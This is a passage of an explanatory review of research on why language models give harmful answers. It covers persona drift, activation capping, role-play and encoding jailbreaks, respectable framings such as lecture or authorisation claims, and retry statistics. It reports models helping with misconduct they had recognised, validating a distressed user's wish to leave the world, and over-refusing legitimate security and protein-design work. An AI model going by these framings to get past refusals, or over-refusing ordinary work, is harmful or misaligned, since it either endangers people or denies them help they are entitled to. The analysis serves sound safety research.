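The researchers also tried 1,100 jailbreaks that assign the model a character likely to help with something harmful. These produced harmful answers in 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent when the questions were asked without a jailbreak. Pushing the models towards the assistant end of the axis significantly reduced the harmful answers, but the models seldom refused outright and usually redirected the question towards a harmless answer. The axis is therefore unlikely to be the same as the refusal direction, although the two may overlap.

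### Which conversations move a model

To see whether models also move without being told to play a role, Lu and colleagues had other models act as users. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects: coding, writing, emotional problems, and the nature of AI. The models moved only slightly in coding and writing conversations and stayed within the assistant's range. They moved much further in conversations about emotional problems and the nature of AI. All three models tested showed this pattern, regardless of which of three other models played the user.

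The models stayed close to their default persona when users made requests such as a defined task, a technical explanation, an edit or practical instructions. They drifted from it in response to messages like emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its own experience, and requests to write in a particular voice. For example, asking the library assistant for a list of novels set in Venice probably wouldn't shift its persona, but asking it to retell a novel's last chapter in the murderer's voice would be more likely to.

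The movement may not build up turn by turn. A statistical model given only the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the language model's position on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far that position moved from the previous answer. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message, though that message depends on what came before.

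The messages came from all four kinds of conversation, and a single message is usually enough to tell a coding session from a talk about grief. The statistical model could therefore predict a low position for the message about grief even if the earlier turns had caused most of the shift. Sending the same final message after several different histories would separate the effect of the message from that of the earlier turns.

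### From a changed persona to a harmful answer

A change of persona doesn't necessarily make a model more dangerous. For example, a library assistant that has taken on the persona of a hermit may be even more secretive than the librarian. To measure how persona relates to harmful answers, Lu and colleagues combined 275 roles with ten harmless questions to generate 2,750 opening turns. They followed each opening with each of 440 harmful questions and recorded how often the model gave a harmful answer.

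Openings further from the assistant end led to more harmful answers, and those at the assistant end very rarely led to harm. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, which when squared means that position accounted for roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. The role itself also mattered. Angels and demons lay about equally far from the Assistant, but demons gave harmful answers more often.

Lu and colleagues infer that leaving the default persona allows a model to adopt harmful traits. That fits the data, but the shift in this experiment came from an explicit instruction to play a role. A model that shifts equally far during a conversation about loneliness may not respond to harmful questions in the same way.

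### Activation capping

If movement along the axis contributes to harmful answers, limiting it should reduce them. Lu and colleagues did this with activation capping, which leaves an activation alone while it stays in the normal range and moves it back when it falls below. At each chosen layer, the rule is

new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length 1, h·v is the position on the axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose τ is 5. An activation at position 8 gives min(3, 0), which is 0, so the activation stays the same. An activation at position 3 gives min(−2, 0), which is −2, so the rule adds two units of v and brings the position up to 5. The rule changes the activation only along the axis.

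The researchers set τ from the positions of 912,000 earlier answers. The 25th percentile, the point below which a quarter of those answers fell, gave the best results. It was also roughly the average position of the default assistant. They capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, in the middle to late part of each network. They did not report capping results for Gemma.

Harmful answers to the role-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60 per cent. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because the researchers changed the model's position but not the prompt. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and a few rose slightly.

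It still leaves a large share of the attacks unexplained. With starting rates between 65 and 89 per cent, a 60 per cent reduction would leave roughly 26 to 35 per cent of the attacks working. The reduction may also be smaller on other jailbreaks, because the researchers chose among many settings partly by how well each performed on attacks from this collection.

### Why calm technical escalation needs another explanation

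When a user escalates gradually on a technical subject, most of the messages ask for explanations or practical steps. Lu and colleagues found that such messages kept models near their default persona. Persona drift therefore probably explains emotional, reflective and role-play conversations better than calm technical ones. This is an inference, because the study's coding conversations had no harmful goal, and models might drift differently when technical questions lead towards one.

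One published example also suggests that practical questions do not wear down the assistant character. Qwen was told to play a broker of inside information, moved away from the assistant end, and answered several unethical requests. The user then asked ordinary questions, such as how an amateur investor should do research, and Qwen's position gradually returned to the normal range. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier harmful requests, but it refused the next one in half of the reruns.

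There is evidence that a long coding session can make a model answer less like an assistant. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) took a real programming session of 1,242 user turns, stopped it at 12 points, and asked 23 models questions such as which programming language they liked best. For comparison, the models also answered after an equal length of meaningless filler. A model might say it had no preferences after the filler but choose Python after the real session. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like it was, and scores fell by at least 0.30 points in 17 of the 23 models. In a later test of newer models, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

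These results qualify the claim that coding leaves the persona unchanged, but they don't show that coding weakens refusals. Ding and colleagues measured tone and stated preferences and did not test jailbreaks. The models continued to identify themselves as AI systems. All 23 models were reading a session that Claude had written, so they may have been copying its tone.

The size of the shift is also uncertain. When judges from five model families scored a wider set of sessions, some found an average shift away from the assistant's manner and others found one towards it. But the timing was consistent. In a larger analysis of 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. Text from unrelated sessions had a comparable effect. These results are not what we would expect if hours of work slowly eroded the persona.

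### Instructions that lose their influence

A developer can also give a model a character through a system prompt, a set of instructions placed at the start of the context. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested how long such instructions last. Two copies of a chatbot received different system prompts, such as always replying in French or being joyful, and talked to each other for eight rounds. At each round, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question and scored how well the answer followed the original instruction.

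On average across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow its partner's. GPT-3.5's adherence to its own instruction also declined significantly. Both models are very old, so the speed of the decline probably doesn't apply to current ones.

Li, Liu and colleagues suspected that the persona shifts because the attention heads give the system prompt less weight as the conversation grows. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, the system prompt's share of attention stayed almost level within each reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If the model had spread its attention evenly, the share would have fallen gradually, with a 100-token system prompt receiving 10 per cent after 1,000 tokens and 5 per cent after 2,000. So length alone doesn't explain the loss, and the arrival of new turns seems to matter.

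The researchers hypothesise that the model follows its instructions less closely as a conversation goes on because its attention to the system prompt falls. Increasing that attention made the model follow the instructions for longer, which gives the hypothesis some support. However, the increase might help even if something else had caused the decline.

The fading influence of early text can't fully explain how a model loses its default persona, because post-training stored that persona in the weights, not at the start of the context. If a library's chatbot were told "never reveal an ending" only in its system prompt, the rule could fade as the chat grew. If the model had learned in training to decline to reveal endings, that habit wouldn't depend on the prompt.

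*Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that assigned characters tended to give way to the model's ordinary behaviour in long dialogues, and that this could improve safety. The characters lasted better when the dialogue kept returning to them. If a reader tells the library assistant to act as a gossip and then asks about opening hours, it may soon go back to its usual behaviour.

### Where conversations settle

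Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns with no person guiding the conversation. The models debated either a copy of themselves or a different model. An attractor state, in their sense, is a stable way of talking that a model tends to reach whatever the topic. They converted each reply into a vector representing its meaning and subtracted the average vector for its topic, so that the remaining differences would reflect how the models talked.

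Conversations between copies of the same model began in a similar place and then separated, with each model moving towards its own region. One measure of this separation is weak evidence. It divides the average squared distance to the nearest other model's endpoints by the spread of the model's own endpoints, and Ko and Geiping treat any value above 1 as separation. But the distance between two sets of endpoints includes the spread within each set, so the ratio always exceeds 1. Two identical sets would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that.

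Repeated runs provide better evidence. Selected debates ended in similar regions when rerun with new random seeds, and the models still separated when they had no assigned side to defend.

When two different models talked, each usually moved part of the way towards the other's region. On a scale where 0 is the endpoint a model reaches when talking to a copy of itself and 1 is its partner's endpoint, Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 0.27 on average and GPT-4.1 nano by 0.67. Haiku also led its partners to comment more on the conversation itself. Some apparent drift may therefore be a model adopting its partner's manner, much as Llama 2 adopted its partner's instructions.

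In a well-known case, Ko and Geiping recount Anthropic's 2025 finding that in more than 90 per cent of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4, the talk moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to messages made mostly of symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy replies with slightly more warmth than it received, so the warmth keeps increasing. Such escalation can't be a general rule, because in the neutral debates the models' opinions levelled off instead of becoming ever more extreme.

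None of these measurements concerned harmful answers. They show that a model can tend to end up in a characteristic state, but in a jailbreak the user keeps steering the conversation elsewhere.

### Drift without an attacker

The therapy-like and philosophical conversations matter here because the simulated users were not trying to defeat any safeguard. In one example from Lu and colleagues, a user pressed Qwen about whether it was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen answered carefully at first but eventually encouraged the user's belief that they had discovered something real. In another, Llama failed to recognise an emergency and endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the same messages with activation capping, the models responded more cautiously and encouraged the users to turn to other people. A real user might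 have written different messages after receiving those replies, so the replays can't show how the conversations would have gone.

OpenAI has acknowledged a similar weakness in ChatGPT. *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) states that safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages gives an answer that goes against the safeguards. A person in distress isn't trying to wear the model down, so an explanation of these failures can't rely on an attacker's skill.

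OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that the company's latest models were more than 95 per cent reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that further changes improved safe responses in long conversations by 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent for harm to others. These figures come from internal tests, and the improvement percentages don't show how often the model still fails. OpenAI still calls the problem a difficult, long-term challenge.

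OpenAI emphasises in its 2026 account that a request can look ordinary on its own but mean something different after earlier signs of distress, and it trains ChatGPT to connect the two. It doesn't attribute the failures to a change of persona. A model could fail to recognise what a request means while still playing its usual helpful character.

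## Why a harmful request can pass as academic or ordinary

The library assistant may reveal an ending to a reader who says she is preparing a lecture, even if nothing in the conversation has changed its judgement or character. It may have overgeneralised from harmless requests and learned to give lecturers whatever they ask for. Or it may have learned to refuse only blunt questions, so its refusals don't cover a request like hers. In the invented example below, the assistant scores helping and refusing, and does whichever scores higher.

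| Request | Helping | Refusing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt question | 2 | 5 | Refuses |
| Lecture request, if helpfulness extends too far | 6 | 5 | Answers |
| Lecture request, if refusal doesn't extend far enough | 2 | 1 | Answers |

The reader gets the same answer either way, but the two cases need different fixes. If helping scores 6, the assistant still has a strong reason to refuse, and training that gives safety more weight could lead it to do so. If refusing scores only 1, giving safety more weight would have little effect, and the assistant needs examples of lecture requests that it should decline.

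### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two failure modes of safety training that roughly match these errors. The first, competing objectives, arises because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. An attack can set these aims against each other, so that refusing would mean disobeying an instruction or continuing the text in an unlikely way. The second, mismatched generalisation, occurs when the model's abilities extend to requests that its safety training never covered.

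Wei and colleagues tested 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. When the researchers sent the requests plainly, GPT-4 answered 3 per cent and Claude answered none. But for every request, at least one method worked on each model.

Instructions that discouraged the usual wording of a refusal led GPT-4 to answer 25 per cent of the requests, while the opposite instructions, used as a control, led it to answer none. This fits the idea of competing objectives, since following the instructions seems to have made the model less likely to refuse.

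The evidence for mismatched generalisation came from requests written in a text encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't read them, and 91 per cent of its replies were unclear. GPT-4 could read them and gave harmful answers to 34 per cent of them. The more capable model had a weakness that the less capable one lacked, because it could read the encoding but didn't reliably refuse harmful requests written in it.

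Wei and colleagues argue that larger models and more data alone will not fix either problem. The training objective rewards a model both for staying close to its pre-trained behaviour and for being safe, so there is a trade-off at any model size. Safety training must also cover each new ability a model gains. They conclude that safety mechanisms may need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

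Training a model against a particular framing can work, but it can also make the model refuse harmless requests. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack in the study, and there is evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. It also refused a harmless control request inside the same role play, apparently because it had learned to refuse based on the framing as well as the harm. It remained vulnerable to other methods.

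Wei and colleagues had no access to the three models' training data, so their evidence about what it covered is indirect. All three models are also now very old.

It is also hard to say which failure mode explains why a scholarly framing works, because both could apply to the same request. The library assistant's refusal training may have contained no lectures, which would be mismatched generalisation. But mentioning a lecture may also make the assistant more inclined to help, which is why *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) lists research and education framings under competing objectives.

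### Why safe behaviour may generalise less well than ability

Shida and colleagues tested whether gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, could resist combinations of techniques that had little effect on their own. The attack success rate rose from 14.3 per cent with a single technique to 71.4 per cent with a combination. They take this as support for mismatched generalisation, because there are far too many possible combinations for safety training to cover.

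The result supports that explanation only weakly. The two rates are exactly one seventh and five sevenths, and the study used seven categories of harm, so the rates seem to be shares of categories rather than of the 70 prompts. Shida and colleagues also suggest that combined techniques overload the model's reasoning about safety, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) study agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions. They argue that safe behaviour can be harder to extend to new tasks even when the agent has learned it perfectly on the old ones, so a lack of training data may not be the only cause of the mismatch.

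The argument uses the Lipschitz constant of a function f, which is the largest value of |f(a) − f(b)| / |a − b| over all pairs of different inputs a and b. It measures how sharply the output can change with a small change in the input.

Suppose the library ranks ten questions by how close they come to the ending. A helpful assistant might give steadily less background as the questions become more specific, from 10 sentences for question 1 to 1 sentence for question 10, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. An assistant that must protect the ending might give 10 sentences up to question 7 and none from question 8 onwards, which makes the constant 10. Someone who had seen only the answers to questions 2, 5 and 9 could guess the helpful assistant's other answers quite accurately, but couldn't tell where the protective one stops answering.

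Slutzky and colleagues proved that, in many cases within a simple class of control problems, the best way to act changes more sharply from task to task when the agent also has to withstand disturbances. They also trained agents, including a small Llama model that managed customer records and an agent that flew a simulated quadcopter, to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher. Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but on new tasks the agents imitated the safe teacher considerably less well than the unsafe one.

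In these experiments, safety means avoiding forbidden states and coping with disturbances rather than refusing requests, so the results apply to chat models only by analogy. The analogy is plausible because a small change in a request can change the right response from full help to refusal. If the analogy holds, narrow refusal data is only part of the problem, and some of the mismatch would remain even if developers had much more refusal data.

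### Refusing by resemblance

Refusal training can also make a model refuse too much, because harmful training requests contain harmless words and events that the model may learn to refuse as well. If the library's examples include "Who killed the countess at the opera?", the assistant may become less willing to say when the opera house was built. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call such harmless cues refusal triggers in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*.

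Xue and colleagues removed the harmful parts from harmful training requests and kept the rest. A version of Llama 3 that no longer refused much declined only 3.6 per cent of the resulting harmless requests. They then fine-tuned it on refusals and general instructions, giving the refusals a fifth of the weight. Afterwards it declined 71.4 per cent of the harmless requests and 45.4 per cent of their loosest paraphrases.

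The tendency to refuse therefore weakened with distance from the training examples. This decline could explain both why models refuse harmless requests that lie close to those examples and why they answer harmful ones that lie far from them. The study measured the decline only for harmless requests, so the explanation for harmful ones is an inference.

The choice of harmless examples greatly affected how often the model refused harmless requests. When Xue and colleagues used about 22,000 general instructions alongside the refusals, the model declined 95.8 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. When they instead used 248 harmless requests that shared cues with the harmful ones, it declined 1.0 per cent. But the share of harmful answers on one benchmark rose from 1.4 to 8.0 per cent. The study detected refusals by looking for stock phrases, which can miss polite evasions.

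*Discern Truth from Falsehood* reports that, after safety fine-tuning, two models resisted more than 90 per cent of toxic prompts but also declined more than 20 per cent of prompts that only looked toxic. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) suggests that stock refusals contribute to these mistaken refusals. If the same opening sentence follows many different harmful requests, a model may connect that sentence with the requests' shared wording instead of their intent.

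The resemblance probably involves more than individual words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,390 exchanges from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the three models, all from 2024, refused 12.2 per cent of them. They refused 30.5 per cent of requests that contained terms associated with attacks, but even without such terms they refused 11.2 per cent.

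Yet those terms and claims of authorisation, taken together, poorly predicted which requests the models would refuse, with an AUROC of 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. A numerical representation of the whole request had an AUROC of 0.83. The models seem to have learned to recognise requests whose meaning is close to harm, and people who defend against attacks have to make such requests.

### What a respectable purpose is worth as evidence

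Requests framed as scholarship, fiction or professional work look legitimate because most of them are. Pre-training data contains histories of crime, detective novels and security manuals, and the great majority of their writers meant no harm. In fine-tuning, most requests that mention a lecture, a story or a job presumably deserve a helpful answer. A model trained on this data would be right to treat these framings as evidence that the user is harmless, at least until people who want to cause harm start using them.

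Suppose 10,000 readers ask the library assistant about endings. Of these, 9,900 are harmless, and 100 want to post the endings online to spoil the novels for everyone else. The odds that a reader is harmless are 99 to 1. At first, 30 per cent of the harmless readers and 5 per cent of the malicious ones mention a lecture. The odds for someone who does so are

99 × (0.30 / 0.05) = 594 to 1

Then word gets around that the lecture framing works, and 90 per cent of the malicious readers copy it. The odds fall to

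99 × (0.30 / 0.90) = 33 to 1

| Group | Harmless readers | Malicious readers | Odds of being harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9,900 | 100 | 99 to 1 |
| Mention a lecture, before copying | 2,970 | 5 | 594 to 1 |
| Mention a lecture, after copying | 2,970 | 90 | 33 to 1 |

The harmless readers haven't changed. But mentioning a lecture used to lower the odds that a reader meant harm to a sixth of the average, and now it raises them to three times the average. An assistant that still relied on the old pattern would overestimate the odds that she was harmless by a factor of 18.

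Whether the assistant should answer also depends on the stakes. Suppose answering one malicious reader does as much damage as turning away 200 harmless ones. The assistant should then answer only when harmless readers outnumber malicious ones by more than 200 to 1. It should refuse a reader who gives no reason, answer one who mentions a lecture before the framing spreads, and refuse one who mentions it afterwards. If answering a malicious reader did only as much damage as turning away 20 harmless ones, it should answer in all three cases. Even after the framing spreads, 33 out of every 34 people who mention a lecture are telling the truth or at least mean no harm.

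Attackers do copy respectable framings. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had posed as legitimate security testers to get help from its models.

Some models may already treat claims of authorisation as suspicious. In the security competition, the models refused 21.8 per cent of requests in which students said they were authorised, and 11.6 per cent of the rest. Students might have made the claim mainly when asking for something sensitive, which could explain part of the difference. But when Campbell and colleagues reworded the requests to remove the claim, refusals fell to 13.7 per cent, so the claim itself also raised refusals.

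They suggest that models have learned to associate claims of authorisation with jailbreaks, or that such a claim draws attention to how sensitive the request is. The first explanation is what we would expect from the calculation once attackers have copied a framing. However, the study's percentages imply that only about 140 requests contained such a claim. The most striking figure, a 50 per cent refusal rate when these requests also contained attack-related terms, appears to be based on about ten requests.

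Repeating a framing over a long conversation could also make it seem more convincing than it should. If the reader mentions her lecture in three messages and the assistant treats each mention as new evidence, it would multiply the odds by six three times, reaching 21,384 to 1. But she decided only once to present herself as a lecturer, so the second and third mentions add very little evidence. None of these studies tests whether models make this mistake.

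### Recognising misconduct and helping with it

*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tests how wording affects whether models refuse requests for help with scientific misconduct. It covers 270 scenarios involving problems such as fabrication, plagiarism and breaches of privacy. Each scenario has four versions that express the misconduct more or less openly, and a fifth that asks for legitimate help. Across 16 models released between 2024 and 2026, the average refusal rate fell steadily as the requests expressed the misconduct less openly.

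| Version | Refused (%) |
|---|---|
| Most overt | 79.4 |
| Overt | 55.5 |
| Covert | 45.4 |
| Most covert | 28.3 |

Newer models generally refused more often, but the gap between overt and covert requests remained.

Worse intentions didn't always make the models more likely to refuse. Among the most overt requests, they refused 90.5 per cent of those from users who seemed naive or misguided, 76.2 per cent of those that were explicit about misconduct, and 71.6 per cent of those that presented misconduct as a shortcut under pressure. An excuse about deadlines seems to have made misconduct look like a practical problem to solve.

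*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (Meguimtsop and Acuna, 2026) tested whether eight models helped with misconduct because they didn't notice it. The models identified 91 per cent of the most covert requests as misconduct when asked whether fulfilling them would violate research standards. But they refused only 33 per cent when they received the same requests as tasks, and they helped with 66 per cent of those they had identified as misconduct.

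The models judged the requests in separate conversations, so the study can't show whether they recognised the misconduct while they were helping with it. Asking directly about misconduct also encourages a model to look for it. The models wrongly labelled about 25 per cent of the legitimate requests as misconduct, which suggests that some of their 91 per cent score on covert misconduct comes from a tendency to answer yes. But the gap between the two rates is large enough to show that the models could tell most covert misconduct from legitimate work when asked.

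The models' knowledge of the rules therefore extended to covert requests better than their refusals did. This result is consistent with evidence that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, although Meguimtsop and Acuna studied the models' behaviour, not their activations.

Meguimtsop and Acuna then had another model rewrite requests, changing one feature at a time. Turning a request for action into a question about whether the action was acceptable had the largest effect, raising refusal from 52 to 88 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase was 29.7 to 42.2 percentage points. The models still recognised at least 94 per cent of the rewritten requests as misconduct. The comparison used only 32 rewritten requests, because the researchers kept only those that passed their checks, but all eight models responded to each one.

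The rise from 52 to 88 per cent mostly shows that models are better at judging an action than at deciding whether to carry it out, not that they became more reluctant. If the reader asks, "Would it be all right to print the murderer's name in the newsletter?", the assistant can say no and suggest a notice without spoilers. That answers her question in full, but the benchmark would presumably count it as a refusal, since the assistant declines to help with the action. Most refusals in SciIntBench were corrective: they also pointed the user to a legitimate alternative.

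Two other rewrites kept the request for action, so they are fairer tests of how concealment affects refusal. Refusal rose from 49 to 65 per cent when the rewrite included the facts that the finished text would hide, and from 55 to 63 per cent when it included the user's personal motive. Another rewrite changed the aim from misleading people to improving the document, but it had no clear effect on the 13 requests that passed the checks.

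A system prompt that told the models to assess each request before responding raised the refusal rate for misconduct requests from 58 to 87 per cent. Reminding them of ten principles of responsible research raised it to 86 per cent. The refusal rate for legitimate requests rose from 2 to 6 per cent with the assessment and to 4 per cent with the reminder.

Models may often fail to apply a judgement they are able to make. The written assessment may also create pressure to refuse, because a model that has just called a request misconduct would contradict itself by helping. Neither explanation fully fits the results for some models. Llama 4 Maverick still refused only 31 per cent of the most covert requests after being instructed to assess them.

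### Disguised requests and changed requests

A framing can hide the harm in a request, or it can change what the user is asking for. Suppose an assistant must keep a murderer's name secret. A user who says "I need the murderer's name for my lecture" is still asking for the secret. A user who says "For my lecture, explain how detective novels mislead their readers" is asking for something else, which the assistant can answer without naming the murderer. Only the first framing can be a jailbreak. Wei and colleagues' definition reflects this by counting an attack as successful only if the model gives an on-topic response to the original request.

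The distinction matters when researchers report very large effects of framing. In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) asked four models to respond to 80 claims by attacking the speaker, pointing to someone else's wrongdoing or changing the subject. The claims ranged from who won a football World Cup to whether the Earth is flat. Kanke tested seven framings and collected almost 24,000 responses.

| Framing | Claude Opus 4.7 refused (%) | GPT-5.5 refused (%) | DeepSeek V4 Pro refused (%) | Grok 4.3 refused (%) |
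|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 37.6 | 32.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| For a political campaign | 85.2 | 100.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| As a debate coach teaching students | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With a stated aim to manipulate | 66.2 | 99.9 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Free choice of trick | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Trick not named | 67.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Trick not named, for a political campaign | 72.0 | 90.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

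GPT-5.5 refused almost every request when the stated aim was to manipulate, but none when it was to teach. Claude Opus 4.7 also refused far less often when the stated aim was teaching, while the other two models hardly ever refused anything. A stated purpose could also increase refusals, as both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused more often when a political campaign was mentioned.

But when the request was framed as teaching, the models named the trick they were demonstrating in 89.2 to 99.1 per cent of responses, as a debate coach would want in examples for students. Some risk remains, because a user could delete the label and use the text to manipulate people.

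The models also hardly ever refused when the prompt gave no purpose but let them choose which trick to use. In that condition, Claude added disclaimers that undercut its own argument in 75.5 per cent of its responses. Kanke notes that the framings differ in several ways, including the role, the format and the stated intent, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

Kanke also concludes that framing matters far more than content, because the average refusal rate varied by only 11 percentage points across the 80 claims. That comparison is somewhat unfair because the 11-point range averages over all the framings and all four models, two of which almost never refused, while the swing of nearly 100 points comes from a single model. Most of the possible harm also lay in the manipulation, which every prompt requested, rather than in the claim about football. The result therefore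 doesn't show that models would ignore the difference between a dangerous subject and a harmless one. Two models scored the responses, and nobody checked a sample of their labels.

The same caution applies to the misconduct study, where turning an instruction into a question about acceptability changed what the user was asking for. It also applies, in the opposite direction, to the 265 refused requests that models almost always answered once they were reworded to ask for an explanation. In each case, researchers need to compare refusal rates and also check whether the answer gives the user what an answer to the original request would have given.

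It can be difficult to judge whether a request that looks academic or ordinary is harmful, because an explanation may contain every step of a procedure and a scene in a novel may contain working instructions. Similarly, an assistant that explains how detective novels mislead their readers by going through the last chapter of one still gives away the ending.

SciIntBench and DeflectBench both used single messages. The framings had large effects on refusal without any earlier turns, as uneven generalisation predicts.

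### The cost of refusing by topic

Refusing every request on a dangerous subject, whatever purpose the user gives, could help a model resist disguised requests, but it would also turn away many people with legitimate reasons to ask. These include researchers who study a disease, teachers who explain how a fraud works, and clinicians who need to know which doses are dangerous to avoid them. A teacher preparing students for an examination on a novel would also get little help if the model refused to discuss a chapter because of its subject.

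These refusals tend to affect important work. In the security competition, the models refused 43.8 per cent of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3 per cent of requests about analysing malicious software. They refused no requests about reading logs, a task that shares little vocabulary with attacks. A person can rephrase a refused request, but Campbell and colleagues point out that an automated agent may fail. Attackers, meanwhile, can use models that don't refuse.

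A model that refuses more often isn't necessarily better at telling risky requests from safe ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on the same 141 requests about protein design. The requests came in groups of three that asked for the same kind of work on a harmless, a borderline or a potentially dangerous biological target. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent.

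Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J to measure how well models distinguish higher-risk requests from lower-risk ones. The score is the share of higher-risk requests a model refuses minus the share of lower-risk requests it refuses. A model that refused 95 per cent of both would score 0, and one that refused 90 per cent of the higher-risk requests and 10 per cent of the lower-risk ones would score 0.8. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although it ranked seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 per cent lower than earlier versions, with no improvement in detecting higher-risk requests.

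A model scores higher when it refuses work on dangerous targets, even though a scientist who studies such a target may be trying to develop a treatment. Weidener and colleagues attribute much of the difference between companies to the services through which people reach the models, rather than to the models' weights. The refusal rates therefore don't show the effect of refusal training alone.

A refusal can be mistaken even when a request involves breaking a rule. If a library had a rule against telling readers when it closes, for example, an assistant would protect nothing by enforcing it. *Blind Refusal* (2026) describes models that decline to help people get around rules without considering whether the rule is just, the authority legitimate or the application fair.

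*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) criticises current refusal systems for blocking harmless defensive work and letting through malicious requests that conceal their intent. It proposes judging a request by five properties: how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much damage it could do, how much it would help defenders, how often legitimate users ask for such things, and how technically complex the request is. The frequency of legitimate requests resembles the prior odds in the lecture example, but most of the other properties concern the answer itself. If the library assistant judged requests this way, it would consider how much of the ending its answer would reveal, and mentioning a lecture wouldn't change that.

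## How much of the effect comes from the conversation itself

Framings can work in a single message, so a success at the end of a long conversation may have little to do with the earlier turns. A reader who talks to the library assistant for an hour gives it a lot of context, but she also gets many chances to ask for the ending. If one of her twenty questions gets it, the earlier turns may have helped, or she may just have asked enough times.

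Extra attempts alone can raise an attack's success rate over several turns, though researchers have often credited the conversation. *AutoAdv* (2025), a study of automated attacks, reports a success rate of 35 per cent with a single turn and 86 per cent over five turns. It attributes the increase to the attacker's use of the model's replies and to an apparent weakening of the model's defences. But five independent attempts with a 35 per cent chance each would succeed at least once 88 per cent of the time, so these two figures give no evidence that context had any effect.

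### Twenty attempts at 5 per cent

If every attempt has the same probability of success, p, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the library assistant gives away an ending 5 per cent of the time when a reader asks for it bluntly. The probability that it refuses 20 times in a row is 0.95^20, or about 0.36, so a reader who asks 20 times has about a 64 per cent chance of getting the ending. This is true even if she starts a new conversation each time, so that context plays no part.

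| Attempts | Chance of at least one success (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 23 |
| 10 | 40 |
| 20 | 64 |
| 50 | 92 |

The calculation assumes that every request is equally difficult. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) instead gives each request its own unknown chance of success, which can change the result a great deal. In each of the three invented libraries below, a single attempt succeeds 5 per cent of the time on average.

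| How the chances are spread | Endings revealed within 20 attempts (%) |
|---|---|
| Every ending has a 5 per cent chance | 64 |
| Half have a 10 per cent chance, the rest have none | 44 |
| One in twenty always comes out, the rest never do | 5 |

Real models fall between these extremes. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried several collections of ready-made multi-turn prompts up to ten times each. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the older CoSafe collection succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini 55.2 per cent of the time on one trial and 66.3 per cent within ten, where the formula predicts more than 99.9 per cent. MultiBreak's own prompts succeeded against a small DeepSeek model 26.6 per cent of the time on one trial and 77.9 per cent within ten, where the formula predicts 95.5 per cent. Retrying helped in both cases, but less than predicted, evidently because the requests that failed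 at first were harder than average.

The attempts must also differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test that sent the same prompt 100 times for each request to a model with random sampling turned off. Only tiny variations in the computation could change the answer, so the 100 attempts gave little more information than one.

An attacker who learns from each reply can exceed the success rate given by the retry formula, because her later attempts are more likely to succeed than her first. She can learn this way within one conversation, or across separate conversations if she keeps notes. The formula is therefore a baseline for comparison, and a multi-turn success rate above it doesn't prove that context has an effect, nor is a rate below it evidence against one.

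### Budgets and the ranking of attacks

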